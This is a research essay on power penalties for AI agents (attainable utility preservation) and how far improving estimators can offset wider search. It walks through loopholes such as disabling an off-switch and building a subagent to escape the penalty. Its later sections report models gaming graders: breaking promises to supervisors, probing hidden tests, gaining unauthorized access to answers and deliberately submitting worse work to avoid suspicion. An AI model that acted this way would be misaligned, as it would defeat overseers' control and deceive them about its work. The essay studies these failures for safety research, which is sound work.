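The numerator is the expected increase in V* from taking action a instead of doing nothing. It leaves out the agent's immediate reward, because the aim is to penalize gains in power, not progress on the task. It also ignores decreases, so the agent can choose a cautious plan or use up a one-off opportunity without a penalty. The denominator is how much the agent would lose by waiting one step, and if that is zero, the agent does nothing. If the agent would lose 0.5 by waiting, and the action raises future attainable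 reward by 0.4 compared with waiting, the penalty is 0.8λ. Dividing by this loss keeps the penalty substantial even when one step makes little difference to the total reward the agent can attain.

This closes the survival loophole. The agent can't collect more task reward than V*, so if it becomes able to collect much more than before, V* must have risen. A machine that held V* down would also limit how well the agent could do its task.

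The revised penalty also helps with accuracy because it requires estimates only for the task, not for unrelated auxiliary rewards, and task training gives the agent a reason to learn them. Training may not fully match what the penalty requires, though, because V* is the value of pursuing the task without a penalty, and a penalized agent may rarely behave that way.

In the gridworld with an off-switch, the original one-step formula let the agent disable the switch and finish the level at any penalty weight up to 1. With the revised formula, the agent disabled the switch only at weights up to 0.125. It is still unknown whether the formula leads to suitably mild behaviour in much richer environments.

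### The subagent objection

Critics then found a loophole that the fix doesn't close. The agent could build a second agent, called a subagent, to do its task. Because doing nothing never incurs a penalty, the original agent could then do nothing forever while the subagent gained any amount of power.

Careful programming can avoid a penalty for building the subagent. Suppose the work takes ten turns. If the subagent is ready after ten turns, it is programmed to restrain the original agent for one turn before starting the task. If the agent pauses for a turn during the work, the subagent is ready a turn later and starts immediately. The task begins at the same time in both cases, so at each turn the agent's prospects are the same whether it works or waits, and the measured increase in power is always zero.

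The same trick works with a separate auxiliary reward. In one gridworld example, this reward is for reaching a red button. The subagent's program helps or hinders the agent just enough to keep the agent's ability to reach the button unchanged, as long as the agent heads straight for it. Otherwise, the subagent can do as it likes.

Comparing the agent's situation with a world in which it never acted makes the trick harder but doesn't eliminate it. In another version of the gridworld, the agent starts eight steps from the red button and incurs a penalty if it gets any closer. Reaching its goal without a penalty takes a 28-step detour. A subagent can take the direct route in nine steps, so building one is worthwhile if the building takes fewer than 19. But the agent must give up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed its orders, the agent could send it to the red button, and the formula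 would count the subagent's position as part of the agent's own power.

Both the survival loophole and the subagent depend on an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. An agent that restricts itself in the right way can keep its attainable utility low while something else acts for it. Proponents of AUP accept that this is a problem but doubt that it rules out the method, because design changes have resolved several earlier objections. They also question whether building a powerful subagent would be the agent's easiest way to avoid a penalty.

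A more accurate estimate wouldn't stop an agent from using a subagent to avoid the penalty, and it might make this easier. The agent has to program the subagent so that the agent's own attainable utility stays almost exactly the same, and an agent with poor estimates would probably get this wrong and be penalized. The sushi experiment by Krakovna and colleagues was a simpler case of accuracy making a flawed objective worse. A weak agent couldn't build a subagent at all, so only more capable agents can use this loophole.

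## When search and accuracy both improve, which effect is larger?

Which effect is larger depends on the kind of errors the estimator makes. If the errors are normally distributed, a modest gain in accuracy offsets a much wider search. If the estimator is right about nearly every plan but badly wrong about a few, those few have to become rarer as fast as the search widens to offset it. In experiments with reward models, larger estimators and more training data delayed overoptimization, but nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with a power penalty.

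### Two offset calculations

Suppose the true scores and errors in the earlier model, which are independent and normally distributed, both have a standard deviation of 1. The expected underestimate in the chosen plan is then 1.77 when the planner compares 100 plans and 3.44 when it compares a million. To bring the underestimate for a million plans down to 1.77, the designers have to cut the error's standard deviation to 0.66.

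| Plans compared | Expected underestimate, same estimator | Error spread that keeps it at 1.77 | Expected true score with that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 3.44 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| 1 billion | 4.30 | 0.58 | 5.3 |

When the search grows 10,000-fold, from 100 plans to a million, the errors need to shrink by only a third to compensate. How much data that takes depends on how fast the estimator learns. If the error's variance falls in proportion to the data, as it does for an average of independent measurements, 2.3 times as much data is enough. If the variance falls only with the tenth root of the data, the estimator needs about 3,900 times as much, which is still less than the 10,000-fold growth in the search.

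Blind spots require a much larger improvement in accuracy to offset a larger search. Suppose the estimator badly underestimates the penalty of one plan in 10,000. A search of 100 plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan, while a search of a million will include about a hundred. To bring the chance back to 1%, the share of such plans has to fall to one in 100 million, a 10,000-fold reduction that matches the increase in search size. Confirming a share that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests of random plans with no bad errors.

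Training could remove blind spots at roughly the required rate. Suppose the M training plans come from the same source as the n plans in the search, and one correctly labelled example is enough to fix a blind spot. A blind spot that covers a share p of all plans matters only if training misses it and the search finds it, which has a probability of:

(1 − p)ᴹ · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Training seldom misses a large blind spot and the search seldom finds a small one, so the probability that training misses a blind spot and the search finds it is limited, whatever the blind spot's size. It is at most 25% if the number of training examples equals the number of candidates searched, 3.5% if there are ten times as many training examples as candidates, and 0.37% if there are a hundred times as many. Designers can therefore hold the risk from each blind spot steady by increasing the training data in proportion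 to the search. They need a higher ratio if there are many separate blind spots, or if each takes many examples to fix.

Heavy-tailed errors fall between these cases. If an error exceeds x with probability proportional to 1/x³, the largest error grows with the cube root of the number of plans. Searching 10,000 times as many plans then requires errors about 22 times smaller to keep the largest error the same.

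Best-of-n can't make any plan more than n times as likely as it was before selection. So for errors of any shape, the mean squared error of the chosen plan is at most n times the average over all plans. Cutting the estimator's mean squared error in proportion to n is therefore always enough to keep this bound from rising.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure of accuracy to prove that every selection method, in its worst case, falls short of a good policy by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). Here ε² is the mean squared error, and C measures how rarely the initial policy produces what the good policy would choose. If the best plan turns up once in 10,000 draws, C is 10,000 and the shortfall is at least 25ε. Finding rarer good plans can therefore require a more accurate estimator, whatever selection method the planner uses.

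### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues measured how much a better estimator helps. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of them. A 6-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons and supplied the true score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gain in true score:

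best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and true scores improved. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from the lower β.

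A small reduction in β greatly increases the number of candidates that can be searched before the true score starts to fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates. Reducing β by a fifth, to 0.16, moves the peak to about 47,000 candidates and raises the gain there from 1.25 to 1.56. But the true score eventually falls whenever β is above zero, so on these curves a larger reward model delays overoptimization without preventing it.

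Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to the two Goodhart mechanisms described earlier. Regressional error lowers α by making the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute β mostly to extremal error, which arises when optimization moves the policy away from the reward model's training data. On this reading, larger reward models mainly reduced extremal error, the more dangerous of the two.

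More data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Averaged over model sizes, making four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Random guessing gives 0.693.

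### How much data a wider search can use

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K exceeds log M by enough, more optimization brings no further gain.

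They derive this from a model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can gain more than:

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

When both terms are large, some policy can gain nearly:

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M))))

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the upper limit on the policy's expected gain comes from picking the best of those. The achievable gain is lower because ranking m responses by comparing every pair takes about m²/2 comparisons, so M comparisons can rank only about √(2M) responses.

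For best-of-n, K is approximately log n − 1. For a wider search to remain useful, M must grow in proportion to n if the upper limit is achievable, and in proportion to n² with the method that Aouad and colleagues prove works. Going from 100 candidates to a million would take between 10,000 and 100 million times as much data, up to constants. The true requirement could be closer to the lower figure if designers choose each comparison based on earlier results, which isn't possible in the model. For example, a knockout tournament finds the best of m responses with m − 1 comparisons.

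This requires much more data than the case of normally distributed errors, partly because the goals differ. In that case the data only has to keep the underestimate from growing, whereas here there must be enough to make use of every additional candidate. The model also treats rewards as independent, as Marklund and colleagues do in their first theorem, so an estimator that generalizes from one plan to similar plans should need less data.

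The model also optimistically assumes that its proxy is the exact expected value of the true reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy further never lowers the expected true reward, but this isn't guaranteed when the proxy is a trained network.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten settings, which included noisy labels and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

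The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. It is weaker evidence of how fast data must grow with n. Aouad and colleagues fitted the slope and intercept freely, so a good fit is compatible with growth in proportion to either n or n². For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), and if log M is the right form, data could grow more slowly than any power of n. They also used the true reward to find each peak, which the designers of a power penalty usually couldn't do.

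### Search or estimator?

Developers with more computing power can spend it on a wider search, a better estimator or both. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studies this choice for language models that generate several answers and use a verifier, such as a set of software tests or another model, to decide which to submit. If the system picks at random among the answers the verifier accepts, its chance of success with n answers is:

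(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, and a is the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The chance of success then rises from 9% with one answer towards a ceiling of 91% as more answers are drawn. Drawing more answers can't raise this ceiling, but a better verifier or a larger share of correct answers can. Halving the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers raises the ceiling to 95%.

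Improving search therefore helps more at first. Iyengar proves that the loss from accepting wrong answers is at most n times the rate at which the verifier accepts them, so a small search does almost as well as it would if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. As n grows, the verifier's errors become the main limit on success. A wider search never makes success less likely with this selection method, but a planner that takes the highest score can do worse as it searches more.

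Iyengar compared several fixed rules for dividing the computing budget between answers and checks on seven benchmarks. Each rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best division in hindsight on at least one benchmark. One rule increases the number of answers in proportion to the budget raised to the 0.57, and the number of checks in proportion to the budget raised to the 0.39. Iyengar's own method, which first measures the verifier's errors on a small set of labelled examples, came within 0.8 points of the best division. A similar method for power penalties would need a set of plans with known true penalties.

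Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of the policy and the judge, and found that increasing either tended to help. In a fit to their results with answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size went with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. Increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the peak true rating was 1,488 with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with a judge of 8 billion parameters and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. These ratings come from a different pool of comparisons than those given earlier. The fit covers only 16 combinations of policy and judge. Among thinking judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

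Both studies suggest that a developer who puts all new computing power into search will eventually waste much of it. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve estimates of task performance, but less reason to improve a power estimate, because an underestimated penalty can leave the agent with more task reward.

### Accuracy where the search goes

An estimator can become more accurate without becoming safer to optimize. Raychev and colleagues saved a thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. One version agreed with the true judge on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs and a later version agreed on 82.3%, but the earlier version produced the better policy. People wrote the stories in the fixed set, whereas during policy training the judge had to compare stories written by the policy.

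Some improvements in accuracy don't affect which output is selected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. Removing that error would make the proxy look much more accurate but wouldn't change best-of-n's selection.

One remedy is to keep collecting data on whatever the optimizer currently produces. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model k times at equal intervals. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true score increases by:

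β · d · log k

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, a single reward model gives a true score of 1.2, and four successive ones give 4.0. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the curve is unreliable at short distances. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction, but they expect retraining to reduce extremal error and not regressional error.

Designers also need a separate check on whether the retraining worked. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) took programs that had passed one set of software tests and ran them through a more thorough set. It notes that the gaps it found would not have shown up if the same tests had been used to select and evaluate the programs. Likewise, a planner that exploits a power estimate will appear to gain little power if designers use that estimate to measure its power.

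### Errors that plans or estimators share

Correlated errors make a wide search less dangerous when the plans that share an error differ in quality. Suppose the million plans in the earlier calculation consist of 100 families of 10,000 variants, and every variant in a family has the same error, so the planner can rank the variants within a family correctly. The expected underestimate falls from 3.44 to about 2.4, and the expected true score rises from 3.44 to about 4.1.

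Correlation between errors also changes how training affects blind spots. If the estimator underestimates the power gained by every plan that works through a particular computer network, one well-chosen training example might correct the error for all of them. Until then, every search that reaches these plans encounters the same error, and testing more plans of other kinds won't reveal it.

Errors that estimators share are more clearly harmful, because they make it less useful to spend computing power on additional estimates. Iyengar found that about a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. A majority vote can even make selection worse than using one judge. Suppose half of all plans are safe and each judge accepts a safe plan 90% of the time. A quarter of the unsafe plans are deceptive, and each of these is accepted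 by 80% of judges. All judges reject the other unsafe plans. If one judge accepts a plan, it is safe 82% of the time. If the majority of a very large panel accepts it, it is safe only 80% of the time, because the panel accepts every deceptive plan. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for this effect on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

In a discussion of the paper, Gao guessed that ten small reward models would do much worse than one model ten times the size, though he had run few such experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is more favourable to combining models. It notes that developers can't always use a larger reward model instead, because reward models usually start from language models that have already had extensive training.

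### From reward models to power estimates

These results from reward models are an imperfect guide to power penalties, mainly because correct labels are harder to get for attainable utility. A person can compare two answers, but nobody can observe attainable utility directly. If an agent tries to maximize an auxiliary reward and collects 5, its attainable utility is at least 5, but it could be much higher. More attempts may miss the same options, so a million of them could be less informative than a million comparisons between answers.

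Training the policy on its task doesn't supply these labels either. To update the SafeLife penalty network, for instance, Turner and colleagues would have had to start the agent in the states its policy now reaches and let it pursue the auxiliary reward from there. This takes more work as the number of auxiliary reward functions grows and the planning horizon lengthens.

A constant error in a reward model is harmless, but a constant error in the penalty estimates can matter because the estimated penalty for doing nothing is always zero. If the estimator sets every other plan's penalty too low by 1, the agent may act when it should have done nothing. The offset calculations also assume that the spread of errors stays fixed as the search widens, but underestimates can grow as planners get stronger. If that doubles the error's standard deviation from 1 to 2, the designers have to cut it by two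 thirds instead of one third to reach 0.66.

Averages are also less reassuring for a power penalty. Gao and colleagues' smooth curves combine many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be erratic. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a true score of −0.34, while the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. A single plan whose power is underestimated could do far more harm than a bad answer to a riddle, because it could leave an agent that nobody can switch off.

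Gao and colleagues distinguish three gaps: the reward model may fail on unfamiliar inputs, it may not fit its training data, and the data may not reflect what people want. Their experiments and those of Aouad and colleagues measure only the first two, because both use a larger reward model to define the true score. For a power penalty, the third gap corresponds to the flaws in the AUP formula, which a planner can continue to exploit even if the estimator improves faster than the search.

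## Would a capable agent avoid the errors in its own estimate?

A capable agent might avoid errors in its power estimate if it cares about how much power it actually gains and treats the estimate only as evidence. If it cares only about getting a low estimate, it has a reason to seek out errors, and greater capability makes it better at finding them. Nobody has a reliable way to train an agent to care about its actual power rather than the estimate, and recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can make language models care more about what their graders reward.

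### Caring about a score or an outcome

The earlier arguments mostly assume that an agent picks whichever plan scores best. Turner, who was lead author on the AUP papers, challenged this assumption in 2022. He considered designs where one part of an AI proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. If the AI's only aim is a high score, a plan that fools the grader succeeds by the AI's own standard.

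He gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard. Suppose she could make him care only about how highly she would rate his plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly overrates plans that involve the gym, so he studies a little less and spends more time there. If he became extremely intelligent, he might find some bizarre plan that she would rate far above any amount of studying. If she had made him care about working hard instead, he would have no reason to favor the plans she overrates.

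An agent that cares about the outcome can still overrate a plan, but it would consider this a mistake, because acting on the error brings it less of what it wants. A capable agent could use its intelligence to help prevent such exploitation by foreseeing which ways of searching lead to these mistakes. For example, if it knows that its estimates are unreliable for strange plans, it can predict that the highest-scoring of a trillion plans will probably be bad, and search less widely.

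Turner's criticism doesn't apply to every agent that scores its options. For example, someone might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He wants a fun day, not a high rating.

Turner also doubts that improving the grader along with the planner would fix a design that maximizes scores. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that can withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Critics replied that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. It could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, which would make it harder to fool than a grader that sees only the finished plan.

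### One suspicious plan, two agents

For a power penalty, let R be a plan's task reward, P its true penalty and P̂ its estimated penalty, with a penalty weight of 1. An agent that minimizes the estimate picks the plan with the highest value of:

R − P̂

A power-averse agent, which doesn't want power and uses the estimate as evidence, picks the plan with the highest value of:

R − E[P | P̂, everything else it knows]

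de Font Reaulx draws a similar contrast for rewards. In the standard theory, the reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent maximizes. In the proposed alternative, rewards are observations that help the agent infer an underlying value, and this value is its real target. Other evidence can then change what the agent wants, just as someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

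Suppose an agent that schedules deliveries has an ordinary plan with a task reward of 5 and a penalty of 1, which it knows to be correct. It also finds a plan to take control of a company's computer network, with a task reward of 9 and an estimated penalty of only 0.5. The agent knows that 95% of such plans have a true penalty of 8 and the rest have a true penalty of 0.5. It also knows that the estimator gives a figure of 0.5 to 10% of the high-penalty plans and 90% of the low-penalty ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this plan's true penalty is 8 is:

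(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 68%

The expected penalty is therefore about 5.6. Suppose the agent can request a free audit, which reveals the true penalty and replaces the estimate with it.

| | Agent that minimizes the estimate | Power-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the network plan | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Score of the ordinary plan | 4 | 4 |
| Choice without an audit | Network plan | Ordinary plan |
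| Expected score with an audit | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Value of the audit to the agent | −3.1 | +1.4 |

Both agents have the same information, and both can work out that the low estimate is probably wrong. The power-averse agent would give up to 1.4 points of reward for the audit, because there is a 32% chance that the network plan is as good as it looks. The other agent would give up to 3.1 points to prevent the audit. If the audit didn't replace the estimate, it would be of no use to that agent.

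The power-averse agent's safety is limited by how well it knows the estimator. If the estimator missed one high-penalty plan in ten but the agent believed it missed one in 200, the agent would expect a score of 7.8 from the network plan. It wouldn't consider an audit worth half a point, and it would be wrong about the penalty 68% of the time.

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction to counter the optimizer's curse. If the agent's prior beliefs and its model of the errors are accurate, its corrected estimate for the chosen plan is right on average, however many plans it compares. If they are inaccurate, a search over many plans will tend to find those for which the correction is too small.

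The correction does not always change the agent's choice. If several plans have the same task reward and equally noisy, normally distributed estimates, the correction moves all the estimates towards the average without changing their order, so the agent chooses the same plan with or without it. A power-averse agent therefore needs to know which of its estimates are unreliable, not just that they contain errors.

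### Can a planner avoid optimizing an evaluation?

Critics replied to Turner that a useful planner may have to search for plans that score well on some internal evaluation. If such planners work better than the alternatives, someone will probably build them, so researchers still need to find out how to make them safe.

Turner answered that he objects to maximizing a score over all possible plans, not to planning. He usually considers at most three plans himself, which come mostly from learned habits of thought, and he expects the errors among such plans to be fairly small. With a language model, the difference can be large. If the model writes, one word at a time, an essay praising a company, the result will probably be sensible. If we instead search all possible texts for the one with the highest score, we may well get the word "good" repeated hundreds of times.

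But considering only a few plans isn't necessarily safe. If training has made the process that generates them very good at producing high-scoring plans, it may also produce plans whose penalties are underestimated. People also join cults without comparing trillions of options, and an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across many more dangerous ideas than any one person does. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed.

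Selection also favours underestimates whether or not the agent intends it. Turner agrees that an agent with good aims can make terrible mistakes. In one example from the debate, a child who wants to work harder asks a friend to operate on his brain. But Turner claims that such an agent's errors should be less extreme because it isn't trying to find them. This is plausible if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, but KataGo was more than 99% confident of winning in many games it went on to lose.

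### Who decides what counts as an error?

An agent can only correct what it regards as an error, and its standard may differ from its designers'. Suppose training has made an agent averse to holding administrator passwords rather than to power in general. It considers a plan in which another program holds the passwords and follows the agent's instructions. However carefully the agent checks this plan, it will correctly conclude that it won't hold any passwords. The designers would call the plan an exploit, but the agent would find no error by its own standard.

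Turner argues that an agent's values don't have to match the designers' exactly. If one person loves pink diamonds and another loves white ones, both will make diamonds if they become extremely capable. An AI that wants only high ratings for its diamond-making plans probably won't make diamonds. Likewise, an agent whose idea of power differs slightly from ours might still avoid most of the ways of gaining power that worry us.

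Critics doubt that the differences would be so harmless. If designers accidentally reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, it may learn to want pictures. Similarly, if a penalty network consistently misses power that an agent gains through other programs, training may teach the agent to avoid only the power that the network detects. The agent's goals would then include the network's error, and more careful checking wouldn't remove it.

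One defence of Turner's position is that a score-maximizing design needs both a grader that the agent can't fool and an agent that aims for high scores from that grader. An agent that aims for the outcome itself needs only the right goal. Critics responded that two small errors can do less harm than one large one. A practical advantage of a separate estimator is that designers can replace it after training, which will change the behaviour of an agent that tries to satisfy it. Changing an agent's goal would probably take more training.

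This objection seems to me to limit Turner's argument without refuting it.

### Which agents does training produce?

The AUP planner in the gridworlds maximizes a score by design, while the SafeLife policy doesn't search when it acts and only repeats what it learned in training.

Turner argues that reward shapes a policy like this without becoming its goal. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it do so, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, training has no such thoughts to strengthen. He made this argument about algorithms that learn directly from the rewards for their actions, and he suspects it matters a great deal how much of an agent's thinking is search.

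On this view, the penalty network in SafeLife helps shape the policy during training. The policy can still exploit errors it came across then, but it wouldn't look for new ones afterwards. An agent that searches for low estimates each time it acts could keep finding new errors for as long as it is in use.

Language models complicate this because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They may already be thinking about what a grader will reward, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since said that he overlooked this in 2022 and now considers it more likely that models will pursue reward directly. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model whose main goal is reward. He distinguishes pursuing reward from finding unintended solutions, such as copying the expected answers into a program, which models often do.

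Behaviour during training reveals little about which kind of agent the designers have. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that competing theories of what AI systems will want all predict behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. A power-averse agent and one that minimizes the estimate will both earn low penalties wherever the estimator is accurate. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that agents that behave alike in training can act very differently in deployment, depending on their motives. It also notes that the model leaves out how an agent's own reflection might change those motives, although Turner's argument relies heavily on reflection.

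### Evidence from language models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two motives by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who want honesty and an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A model motivated by its developers' wishes should follow the leaders in both cases, while one motivated by its score should follow the grader.

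They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
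| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional EU law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was weak or uncertain on some of the coding tests, and all the versions came from a single training run.

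Training models to exploit their graders made them shift further towards the grader's preference on one feature of coding style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results weaken the hope that more training will by default make an agent treat a grader's errors as mistakes. They don't show that the models searched for inputs that would fool the grader, since the documents described what it rewarded. They also don't contradict Turner's narrower prediction about models interfering with the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward function but almost never did in about 33,000 trials.

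Models have also responded to checks much as the estimate-minimizing agent would. According to the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what a hidden test set contained. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. An agent with a power penalty could use audits to learn where the estimator is wrong, or choose plans whose estimates are just high enough to avoid attention. However, none of these cases involved a power estimate, and no experiment described here gave an agent the chance to check an estimate that looked too low.

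Models can also misjudge what a grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model may recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. An agent with equally mistaken beliefs about a penalty estimator would be worse at exploiting it. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. An agent that seems power-averse in a test may therefore only have worked out that the test rewards avoiding power.
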